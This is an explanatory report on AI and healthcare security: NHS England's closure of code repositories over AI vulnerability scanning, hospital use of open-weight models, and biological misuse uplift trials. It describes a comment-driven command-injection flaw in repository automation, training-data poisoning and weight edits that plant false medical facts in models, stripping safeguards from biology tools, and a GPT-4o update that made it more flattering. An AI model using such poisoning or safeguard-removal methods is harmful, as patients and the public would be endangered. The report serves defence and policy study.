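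The last part of the argument for the closure is that NHS England had just learned of real flaws, and checking hundreds of repositories individually takes much longer than hiding them all. Closing a harmless repository by mistake would deprive other programmers of some useful code for a few months, while leaving a dangerous one open might let an attacker reach patient records. Saif Abed, who runs a health cybersecurity consultancy, called the closure a sensible temporary step. He expected NHS England to follow it with a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to deal with it.

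Kimmich and John think closing the code gains little time, because open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months. They conclude that a closure based on one model's abilities soon goes out of date. But the short lag also gives NHS England a reason to hurry, since more criminals will soon be able to scan any code that is still public. Either way, the extra time helps only if staff use it to fix the code.

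### The Government Digital Service's reply

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets technology standards across government, told public bodies on 14 May to keep publishing code. The Stack's *UK gov tells public sector to keep publishing code* connected this advice to the NHS closures, although GDS did not name NHS England.

In *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, GDS considers the advantage that source code gives attackers modest, and usually less important than whether a system has weaknesses and how quickly its owner can fix them. GDS bases this on user research that it does not describe, and it gives no figures, so "modest" is an informed judgement, not a measurement.

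An invented example shows how GDS could be right and where NHS England might still be partly right. Suppose a live service has a serious flaw. Attackers have a 2% chance per day of finding and using it if they can read the code, and 1% if they cannot.

| Time to fix the flaw | Chance of attack, code public | Chance of attack, code private |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 13% | 7% |
| 60 days | 70% | 45% |

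A team that publishes its code and repairs it in a week is much safer than one that hides its code and takes two months. But for the slow team, hiding the code still cuts the chance of an attack by 25 percentage points. These figures assume that attackers do not already have a copy.

GDS does not want slow teams to rely on this. It sets a minimum standard for any public repository and the system that runs on it:

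- a named owner and a plan for maintaining the code
- a contact for people who find vulnerabilities, and a process for handling their reports
- no passwords, keys or sensitive operational details in the code, such as internal network addresses
- evidence that the team designed the system securely
- automatic checks for vulnerabilities, leaked keys and outdated components
- agreed deadlines for fixing serious flaws, and proof that the team meets them
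- clear labels on code that nobody maintains, with any service that still runs on it either shut down or given an owner

A team that cannot meet the standard has to find the staff to do so or retire the system. GDS rules out closing the code as a substitute, because that leaves the flaws in place and may reduce the pressure on managers to fix them. If NHS England did lack the capacity to maintain its open-source software, as the source said in December, GDS would regard that as a reason to hire people or shut systems down.

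This is sound advice for a service that people can do without. A hospital may not be able to retire an ageing blood-results system until a replacement is ready, and hiring engineers takes months. GDS says little about what to do in the meantime, which is when secrecy would help most.

GDS allows exceptions for systems that already meet the standard. A team seeking one has to write a short threat model stating who the attacker is, what they would gain from publication, and how this could realistically lead to harm. GDS wants each exception to be narrow, time-limited and periodically reapproved. NHS England did the reverse in April by closing all code by default and asking teams to justify keeping it public.

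GDS has no reliable way to enforce its advice. Kimmich and John point out that NHS England already had open-source policies and dropped them after one alarming briefing. GDS warns that other departments could easily copy a broad argument about AI to justify closing their code.

### What closing can still hide

Eden's simplest objection is that the closure came too late. Before the deadline he helped back up every NHS repository, and the licences allow people to republish the copies. Hackaday's *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* describes another public archive of code that British government bodies have taken down. An attacker can probably still get the NHS code as it stood in early May.

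The closure can still hide code changed after that, including new mistakes, and it keeps attackers from studying new fixes during the patch gap. Well-maintained services benefit most because their code changes quickly. The archived copies still match the neglected systems that worry security staff most, so the closure protects those systems least.

AI models are less reliable when source code is hidden, so Eden goes too far when he also argues, on his blog shkspr.mobi, that AI tools work just as well without it. Mythos Preview's attacks on Windows are a poor guide to NHS web services, because anyone can install Windows and reverse-engineer it. An NHS web service runs on the health service's own servers, where an outsider can only send it requests and study the responses, so hiding its code conceals more than Eden acknowledges.

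Attackers can still find many flaws without seeing the source code. A May statement by the campaign group FSFE, *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026), lists other things they can examine, including a service's interfaces and the ready-made components it uses. Those components matter because most modern software consists largely of code that other people wrote. HSJ reported in *NHSE locks down ‘open source’ code over Mythos AI fears* that the flaws behind the closure were in "commonly used software". If the flaws were in shared components, closing NHS repositories would hide which services used those components but not the flaws themselves. That would help explain why Harbuz, who reported the flaws, said that restricting access "will not improve security".

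Eden's strongest objection is that most of the repositories contain nothing an attacker could use. He describes them as mainly data sets, internal tools, guidance, research tools and web page designs. The repository names on one NHS GitHub account fit that description. Linuxiac's *NHS England May Make Public GitHub Repositories Private Over AI Concerns* (2026) lists a service manual, a prototype kit, accessibility training and code for cookie notices.

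He also cites the NHS's Covid contact-tracing app. Millions of people installed it, hostile states had good reason to study it, and publishing its code caused no security incidents. But this was one closely watched app, written years before AI models could find flaws as well as they can now, so it is weak evidence about neglected code in 2026.

A repository with unremarkable code can still be dangerous if its automation is insecure. Government teams found one, supporting an important digital service, that ran automated tasks whenever somebody commented on a proposed change. A stranger could have hidden commands in a comment and the system would have run them, allowing the attacker to steal the automation's keys and approve changes to the code. Making the repository private would have stopped strangers from commenting, which favours closure, but fixing the automation also removes the danger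 and protects against malicious insiders as well.

### What the NHS loses by closing

Opponents of the closure also say that the NHS loses free help from outside experts, and that other health bodies may pay for software that already exists. Tens of thousands of NHS web pages refer to the repositories, according to Eden, and somebody would have to correct the links. A closure meant to be temporary can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. GDS says the code becomes harder to publish again the longer it stays private, because teams stop writing it with outside readers in mind.

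Closing code may also slow down defenders' use of AI. Government teams could send public code to the companies that run the models after little extra checking, because officials had already cleared it for publication. Private code needs more review before teams can share it outside government.

But an owner can have code checked without publishing it. The government of Alberta, in Canada, used Claude to review 3,400 repositories containing 466 million lines of code, according to HTN's *Government of Alberta uses Claude AI to locate and fix cyber security* (2026). Most of these systems had never had a systematic security review. The British government also plans to extend its scans to private code. If NHS England has checked its private code in this way since May, it has lost less scrutiny than its critics fear, but it has not published any results that would show this.

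### The ControlPlane scan

In November, Chris Nesbitt-Smith, a researcher at the security company ControlPlane, gave both sides new evidence. He used Claude Opus and Sonnet, which anyone can pay to use, on a laptop to scan 349 public repositories belonging to 33 UK public bodies. About two thirds had security problems, and he found more than 100 serious flaws. He told WIRED that the flaws were "all daft stuff" that a routine check could have caught.

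The worst case involved the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England. Its staff accidentally published a working key to its Microsoft accounts, and the key stayed visible for 18 months, according to ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*. Anyone who found it could have read and changed the inspectorate's shared files, including staff records and legal evidence. Nesbitt-Smith said an attacker could also have used it to install ransomware.

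Supporters of closure can fairly say that strangers would never have seen this key in a private repository. The scan also confirms that someone with modest resources can now search the whole public sector for such mistakes. Olly Maxwell of the security company Huntress told ITPro that public bodies should assume attackers have already found whatever a lone researcher can, and that skilled attackers often save a working key for later.

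The same case shows how openness can help. An outsider found the key and reported it, and the Inspectorate fixed the problem within 20 minutes. The Inspectorate said its monitoring had already picked up his activity and that nobody had stolen any data. If it had only hidden the repository, the key would still have worked for anyone who had copied it during those 18 months.

Keeping the source code private would not have hidden a flaw in the Scottish government's open data portal, because the code that every visitor's browser downloads to display the page contained an administrator's key with no expiry date. Nesbitt-Smith reported the flaw in June, and the portal has since closed permanently. He called closing repositories before fixing them the "worst scenario", because attackers probably have copies and can tell from the closure where to look, according to Infobae's *Un investigador usó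 IA de Anthropic para hallar más de 100 fallas* (2026).

He did not scan a matching set of private repositories, so his results do not show whether public code is more or less secure than private code. The best-known cases came from planning, education and the Scottish government and are only indirect evidence about the NHS. His findings do show that many public bodies fall short of the minimum standard that GDS said in May they should already be meeting.

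### Two repositories under the GDS test

The threat model that GDS asks for produces very different results for different kinds of code. The table shows the results for two invented NHS repositories. One is a design kit with the buttons, forms and page layouts for NHS websites. The other is the code of a live service where patients log in to see their test results.

| Question | Web design kit | Live test-results service |
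|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | A fraudster who wants to build a fake NHS website | A criminal group that steals records and demands a ransom |
| What does publication add? | Almost nothing, since every visitor's browser already downloads the same designs | An account of how the service checks who is asking and which results they may see |
| What is the realistic path to harm? | The fraudster copies the look of the site, which is just as easy without the repository | A model finds a missing check, and the group uses it to download other patients' results |
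| Decision | Keep it public | Keep most of it public, and close specific parts until a set date |

The design kit's one other risk is that an attacker could slip malicious code into it, and every website using the kit could then pass that code on to visitors. Careful review of every proposed change protects against this, but a private kit would need the same review, so NHS England would gain almost nothing by making the kit private.

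The test-results service first has to meet the minimum standard. If nobody owns it or nobody can install urgent fixes, GDS would not allow an exception, and the NHS would have to repair or retire it. If it meets the standard, the team could keep a few parts private while they are sensitive, such as the rules that decide when a login looks suspicious. The team could also hide a part with a known flaw until they have installed the fix, then publish it again.

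The test works less well for undiscovered flaws, which were NHS England's main worry, because a team cannot describe a specific path to harm through a mistake it does not know about. But the team can look for such mistakes with the same models an attacker would use, and at the prices the government paid, the model fees are small next to the cost of running a patient service. A reasonable exception would therefore make the live service's code private for the few weeks it takes to scan it and make urgent repairs.

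On this test, NHS England could probably have defended briefly closing the code for its patient-facing services in May. It would have found it much harder to defend closing design kits and training material, or still closing more code in November without a published threat model.

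## Open models in hospitals and clinics

Health services also use open models that other people publish. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 820 Chinese hospitals had deployed DeepSeek models by May 2025, for uses such as diagnosis, patient education and hospital management. Some European university hospitals run Llama or Qwen models on their own computers, usually for privacy. The hospital must then do work that the provider of a closed model would otherwise do, such as securing the model and replacing it if it proves faulty.

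### What local hosting protects

With local hosting, a hospital copies the weights to its own server once. After that, patients' notes travel only over the hospital's network, and the server can work without an internet connection. The hospital no longer depends on a provider's promises about how long it keeps the notes or whether it trains on them.

An open model gives this protection only if the hospital runs it itself. Many people use DeepSeek models through the company's website, which receives everything they type. Yang and colleagues used the website for their tests, after removing names and other identifying details from the records. DeepSeek had no business version, so they could only switch off a setting that let the company use their data to improve its models.

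Local hosting also does little to protect patient data from people already inside the network. If the server logs its requests, the logs may hold notes from every department, which an intruder or a curious employee could read. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, point out that an ordinary data breach is often an easier way to get patient information than extracting it from a model.

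The hardware can be expensive. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion weights, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026). At one byte per weight, storing them takes 552 gigabytes of memory, or at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes each, and processing notes takes more. Much smaller models exist for clinics with little money or a poor internet connection. *MedPsy* (2026) presents a medical model with 4 billion weights, which could fit in about 2 gigabytes at half a byte per weight. The model scored higher than Google's 27-billion-weight MedGemma on HealthBench, which grades responses in health conversations against criteria written by doctors.

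A clinic with a good internet connection may find a closed model cheaper than an open one. In November 2026 OpenAI charged $0.10 per million tokens sent to GPT-6 Luna, while DeepSeek charged $0.30 for V4.1 Flash on its own service.

### Fixed versions and local changes

A hospital can keep using the exact version of a downloaded model that it or researchers have tested, whereas a closed provider may withdraw a tested version. This matters because medical research is slow. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) covers 11,628 publications. By mid-2026, the newest model that a study named was on average about 18 months old when the study appeared. Among randomised trials that named a model, 62% had tested a family that its developer no longer updated. But half of these trials did not identify the version precisely, so even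 with an open model, a hospital could not be sure of using the same one.

A hospital can also train an open model further on its own notes, to teach it local abbreviations or letter formats. This can damage the model's other abilities. *Fully Open Meditron* (2026) reports that extra medical training cut one model's average score on three general tests from 54 to 41, although another model improved slightly. Medical training may not be necessary. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, medical models did no better overall than general ones.

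Writing better instructions is an inexpensive first step for a hospital that wants better results from a local model. *NIBench* (2026) tested 11 closed models and eight locally hosted open ones on 56 brain-imaging tasks. Every closed model beat every open one. When the researchers withheld the written protocol for the analysis, scores fell by an average of 9 percentage points for the closed models and 38 for the open ones. A hospital with a small local model therefore has more to gain from spelling out each step than one using a closed model.

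### How open models compare with closed ones

An open model first matched a leading closed one on difficult diagnoses in 2025, though both models are now long out of date. *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (Buckley, Crowe and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 70 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that GPT-4 had already attempted. Llama's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 70% of cases and GPT-4's in 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. Llama did about as well on 22 cases published after its training data ended, so it had probably not just memorised the answers.

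*InclusionMed* (2026) tested 22 current models on five benchmarks, which cover clinicians' questions, work in patient records, diagnosis, medical computing and hospital administration. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the best open-weight model and came sixth overall. The table compares its scores with those of two closed models on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
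|---|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 43.7 | 45.1 | 48.9 |
| Work in patient records | 55.0 | 46.0 | 61.0 |
| Hospital administration | 21.3 | 16.0 | 22.2 |
| Clinicians' questions on psychiatry | 30.0 | 70.2 | 64.6 |
| Clinicians' questions on safety and ethics | 21.0 | 62.5 | 58.9 |

A hospital that looked only at the overall score could miss how badly DeepSeek did on psychiatry and safety. An OpenAI model marked the answers to the clinicians' questions, which might favour GPT-6 Astra, but Claude's scores suggest that most of the gap is real. The benchmarks also provide little evidence about poorer countries, where clinics might need a local model most. Of the 338 tasks whose country the researchers could identify, 318 came from the United States.

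Open models also differ greatly from one another. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models question 333 simulated patients, order tests and make a diagnosis. A model passed a case only if it got the diagnosis right and left out no required question or test. Of the open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 passed 23.4% of the cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 8.1%, compared with 29.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 24.3% for GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek V4 Pro diagnosed far more patients correctly when it was given all the background at once than when it had to ask for it. Such a model might be useful for summarising charts but a poor choice for a chatbot that assesses patients.

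Closed models are not always safer than open ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested four closed and five open-weight models on 2,005 cancer-care decisions. Two of the closed models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, made unsafe commitments three to five times as often as the other seven, for example by choosing a treatment when they should have asked for more information. All nine models got the same 42% of decisions wrong, so a second model would often have missed the first one's mistake.

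Benchmarks cannot show whether patients do better. Only 2.5% of the publications Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined were randomised, controlled or prospective studies. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* describes a locally hosted system that checks nursing records. The share of records with omissions fell from 7.19% to 1.79%, and checking each record took about a third as long. In *Performance and Effectiveness of DeepSeek in Assisting Diagnosis*, DeepSeek helped junior doctors diagnose 200 past intensive-care cases faster and more accurately. Both results are encouraging, but neither measures whether patients recovered sooner or suffered less harm. The evidence for closed models has similar limits. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a 10-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 doctors used Gemini 2.5 Pro and reported less burnout,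 with modest time savings.

### Corrupted training data and altered weights

Developers train models on text from the web, where anyone can plant false medical claims. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues tested how much planted text it takes to corrupt a model. They used AI to write medical misinformation, mixed it into the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, and trained models on the result. NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, reports that changing 0.001% of the training data made harmful answers significantly more common. In a collection of 100 billion tokens, that is one million tokens, or roughly 1,500 pages. An attacker could hide such misinformation in web page code that visitors don't see, shortly before a developer collects its data.

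Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the corrupted models. A likely reason is that benchmarks cover all of medicine, while an attacker can target a few topics. If a model has learned false claims about one vaccine, and only two of 1,000 questions concern that vaccine, its score falls by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The same attack could affect closed models, since their developers also use web text. Downloaded models carry a further risk because someone can alter the weights after release. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes changing 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false medical facts while preserving its performance on other medical tasks. An attacker could post such a copy online under a name very similar to the original's.

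To guard against altered copies, a hospital should download the model from the developer's own account and compute the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one weight changes. If the code matches the one the developer published, nobody has altered the file. A compressed version has a different hash, so a hospital that needs one should make it from the verified original.

A matching hash does not help if the training data was corrupt, because the developer published the faulty model without knowing it. The hospital has to test the model's answers on topics where mistakes would hurt its own patients, such as drug doses and allergies. Alber's team also built a tool that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content from corrupted models, missing about one harmful item in 12.

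### Patient information in the weights

Patient data can end up in a model's weights when somebody trains the model on patient records. A hospital that only runs a downloaded model does not create this risk, because asking the model about a patient does not change its weights.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained language models on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals to help with diagnosis. The models became more accurate but also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected information from the records. The researchers read 200 outputs and found 98 further cases of potentially sensitive details, such as family relationships and stigmatised diagnoses. Anyone who downloaded such a model could search it for similar material indefinitely.

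A small model trained on patients' coded histories, with no free text, leaked much less. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained it on the records of 228,508 patients in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. In one version, they added a random label, A or B, to the end of each history, so the model could predict the label better than chance only by memorising it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recall, the model scored 0.549 for patients in its training data and 0.500 for others. A model that the researchers deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 1, which shows that the test detects strong memorisation. According to Li and colleagues, larger models memorise more, so the reassuring result may not hold for larger models.

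Before sharing weights trained on patient records, a hospital should test what outsiders could extract. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, offer tests that vary how much an attacker already knows. Given only basic facts such as age, the model they tested revealed no patient's sensitive diagnosis, but given 50 codes from a patient's record, it sometimes revealed one.

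A correct prediction may come from medical inference rather than a leak. For example, the model often predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of certain immune cells, which is a reasonable inference. But it also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts for a 48-year-old when given little except a history of falls. That result needs investigation, because the model may have memorized a real patient's data. If a hospital cannot rule out memorization, it should treat the weights as patient data and keep them on its own machines.

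### Faulty models that nobody recalls

The developer of an open model cannot update downloaded copies, so hospitals may keep running a faulty version after a corrected one is available. Some hospitals may not know they have the model, because a supplier has built it into a product under another name.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model leaves out an allergy in one of every 500 discharge summaries, and that a hospital produces 100 summaries a day. If the hospital installs the correction six months late, the delay will send about 36 patients home with a summary that omits an allergy.

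A version register makes such delays less likely. It lists each model in use, with the developer's exact version, the file's hash, any local training or instructions, the departments that use it, and a named person who watches for the developer's warnings. Suppliers should have to provide the same details for models inside their products. Exact versions matter because developers reuse names. For example, the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that *InclusionMed* tested was a release labelled 1017.

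The hospital also has to test the corrected version on its own cases before switching, because a new version can introduce new faults. If the hospital trained the old version on local notes, it has to repeat that training. Small tests often miss rare errors. A test of 100 summaries has an 18% chance of including at least one of the missing allergies in the example, and the hospital would need about 1,500 summaries for a 95% chance. Most hospitals cannot check that many by hand for every update, so they also need staff to report errors once the model is in use.

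### Who is responsible for an adapted model

Developers of open models usually accept no liability. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash under the MIT licence, whose terms offer the model "as is" and disclaim liability for any damage. The hospital, or a supplier that adapts the model for it, therefore carries most of the legal risk.

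In the United States, a hospital remains responsible for its patients' records under the privacy law HIPAA. It can treat records as de-identified once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier, provided it does not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone. In a legal analysis, Tonekaboni and colleagues say that evidence of a model reproducing patient information could undermine the records' de-identified status, though the law is unsettled. If a model's bad advice injures a patient, the hospital and its doctors can face malpractice claims under state law. The Food and Drug Administration may also regulate the software as a medical device, depending on what it does.

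The European Union places more explicit duties on whoever changes a model. A hospital that decides how to use patient records is normally responsible for them under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and a model's output can count as personal data even if it doesn't include a name. The AI Act treats clinical AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment or helps keep such a device safe. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on its provider's duties, although the EU has postponed these duties for medical devices until August 2028. A new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and can treat whoever substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrains a model could therefore owe compensation for a defect even if the hospital was not careless.

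In the United Kingdom, a hospital has similar data protection duties, and an NHS trust is liable for its staff's negligence. NHS safety standards set separate duties for the maker of health software and the organisation that deploys it, and a trust that adapts a model may have to meet both. In Great Britain, a trust can generally make a medical device for its own patients without the certification that a commercial manufacturer needs, but it may lose that exemption if it passes the adapted model to another trust. Courts in all three places have decided very few cases about adapted models, so a hospital that buys from a supplier should settle in the contract who pays for errors and who installs corrections.

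### The same risks in closed services

A closed service avoids some of these risks but adds others, because the hospital has to send patient text to the provider. A contract limits what the provider may do with that text, but a breach at the provider could expose data from many hospitals at once.

The provider can also change the model without the hospital's agreement. A hospital that had validated GPT-4o before the April 2025 update, which made the model more flattering, would have been using a version it had not tested until OpenAI reversed the change. Some providers let customers choose a dated version, which prevents most unannounced changes until the provider retires that version.

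Customers can also corrupt a closed model if the provider lets them train it further. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that GPT-4o's benchmark scores stayed similar after it was trained on poisoned medical data. A hospital therefore needs its own tests whether its model is open or closed.

A closed service stops when the provider has an outage, when the hospital loses its internet connection, or when a government intervenes, as the United States did with Fable 5 in June 2026. A local model keeps working in all three cases. But it stops when the hospital shuts down its own computers, as University of New Mexico staff did during the October 2026 intrusion, so doctors still need a way to work without either kind of model.

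## Biological misuse and public health

Open models could also harm public health by helping someone start an outbreak. Even a small attack puts heavy demands on a health system. In 2001, letters containing a biological agent infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. Doctors gave 32,000 people preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. But the abilities that might help an attacker could also help scientists detect an outbreak or develop a vaccine.

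### Language models and biological design tools

General language models such as GLM-5.3 and Claude could advise a novice, since they can explain a scientific paper, suggest a plan and help work out why an experiment failed. Biological design tools learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and mainly help specialists. A geneticist might use Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, to predict what a mutation does or to propose a new sequence.

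Publishing a language model's weights ends the kind of monitoring that let Anthropic identify scientists doing worrying work with Claude. Biological design tools mostly continue or score sequences, so they have little opportunity to refuse a request, and their developers rely mainly on leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data. Publishing the weights lets users train the tool on those sequences, but also lets scientists adapt it to their own research.

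GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove the safeguards from open biological design tools. Someone with little programming skill might therefore be able to do work that used to require a specialist.

### What open models know and what they refuse

Language models have outscored experts on some written biology tests since early 2025. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Open models now also outscore experts on some of these tests. In November 2026, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared 13 open-weight models, including the company's own Beam, on four tests for which expert scores exist.

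| Subject | Questions | Expert score | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | 96 | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% (Beam) |

Except in virology, the expert score is higher than the average expert's score. All 13 models passed it on the pathogen test, and the weakest scored 48.3%. These results are good evidence that people can now download models with expert-level knowledge of laboratory problems. They do not show that a user could apply that knowledge, because the tests did not require anyone to carry out an experiment.

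Models also differ in how often they answer sensitive biology questions. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July, the model, which was the best of the 13 at virology, answered such questions more often than US models did. Reflection AI gave all 13 models 398 high-risk biology requests and 144 harmless ones. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk requests, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. The other ten each refused 35.9% or less.

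Every model answered at least 97% of the harmless questions, so the cautious models lost little usefulness for ordinary biology. Most developers could probably have trained their models to refuse more of the high-risk requests. However, 149 of those requests concerned legitimate research that somebody could exploit, and a vaccine scientist might want answers to some of them. The test also did not cover copies that somebody has modified to stop them refusing.

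### Whether models help novices

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do with a model than with the internet alone. Measured uplift depends heavily on whether the work takes place on a computer or in a laboratory.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices computer-based problems from eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. With models from around mid-2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use a model. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so keeping models closed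 was not a strong barrier at the time either.

The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that many users did not know how to get the best answers from a model or could not recognise them. Only ten people took the written tests, each answering many questions, so the result depends a good deal on how those ten worked.

The largest laboratory trial found much less benefit. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of making a virus. They had no teachers or written instructions, and had to choose materials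 from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had the models' safety filters turned off, so refusals do not explain the lack of improvement. The models often gave wrong details about materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% range for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. When Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers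 tracked.

Only small trials have used newer open models. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours with either Beam or Kimi K3 to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the ten Kimi K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total.

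Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial had no group working without a model, so it cannot establish this. The average is also a poor guide to the danger, because one capable person matters more than nine who make no progress. However, nobody tested whether even the best plan would work in a laboratory.

The table lists these trials alongside an earlier one by OpenAI, as summarised in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

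| Trial | People | Models | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4 | Written | At most a mild benefit, not statistically significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several, around mid-2025 | On a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Several, mid-2025 | In a laboratory | No significant difference in completion |
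| Reflection AI | 20 novices | Beam and Kimi K3, 2026 | Written plan | Most scored zero, with no group lacking a model |

### Information or hands-on skill

Experts disagree about whether information or hands-on skill is the main obstacle to biological misuse. If it is information, publishing a model that explains laboratory work could greatly increase the number of people able to cause harm. If it is skill, such as keeping a sample free of contamination, users will usually still fail even with a model's instructions. The laboratory trial supports the view that skill matters more, since models with excellent test scores barely changed how many novices finished.

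Zhang and colleagues take the first view more seriously, arguing that models are widening the pool of people who could get enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse. The people most likely to reach that point may not be complete novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with some university training in biology could gain more, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. The researchers Anthropic banned were scientists. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience affected how much participants benefited, but they could check this for only one task, and few participants had much experience.

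Both views can be partly right, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a project has three steps that depend on knowledge and two that depend on skill, and a person has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of finishing is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a model raises the chance for each knowledge step to 90%, the chance of finishing rises to about 18%. If the chance for each skill step is only 5%, the model still multiplies the chance of finishing by about six, but only from 0.03% to 0.18%. Information can therefore greatly increase the number of successes when many people try, even if the skill steps keep success rare.

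Automation could lower the skill barrier, because a person who sends instructions to a machine needs less manual skill than one working alone. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of producing one protein from $698 to $422 per gram. Hindustan Times reports that people still had to keep the laboratory running. A company that owns such equipment can also check who uses it.

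Forecasters expect other obstacles to remain even if models improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they would expect the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. That is still a large increase in a very serious risk. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

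The laboratory trial is the best evidence so far, but it used models that are now more than a year old. A new trial of late-2026 models, including open ones, with some trained biologists among the participants, would do more to settle the disagreement than another written test.

### Leaving viruses out of genome models

The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, animals and plants, from its training data because they did not want the open model to help people design viruses that cause human disease. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed viral sequences and sequences from an official US list of dangerous agents and toxins.

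Public databases still contain many of the missing sequences, so two teams retrained the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 to see how much of the lost ability would return.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) retrained the model on some viruses and tested it on others. It quickly became better at predicting the sequences of close relatives, but for more distant relatives it improved only partly in one experiment and not significantly in another. Excluding a broad group of viruses from the training data therefore protects more than excluding a single species, which protects very little. They also found that, before retraining, the model's internal activity already contained some information about how mutations affect human viruses, although it had not trained on those viruses.

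Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, retrained Evo 2 on 110 viral genomes and tested how well it could identify mutations that help a virus absent from its training data escape the immune system. It scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A tool that other researchers had built for this purpose scored 0.8. Because a better tool already exists, the retrained model adds little risk for this task, but one general model might help with many tasks that have no specialised tool.

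Neither team tested whether a retrained Evo 2 could design a working virus, the ability its developers most wanted to withhold. Black and colleagues also had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could process at once, so they may have underestimated what an attacker with more computing power could do.

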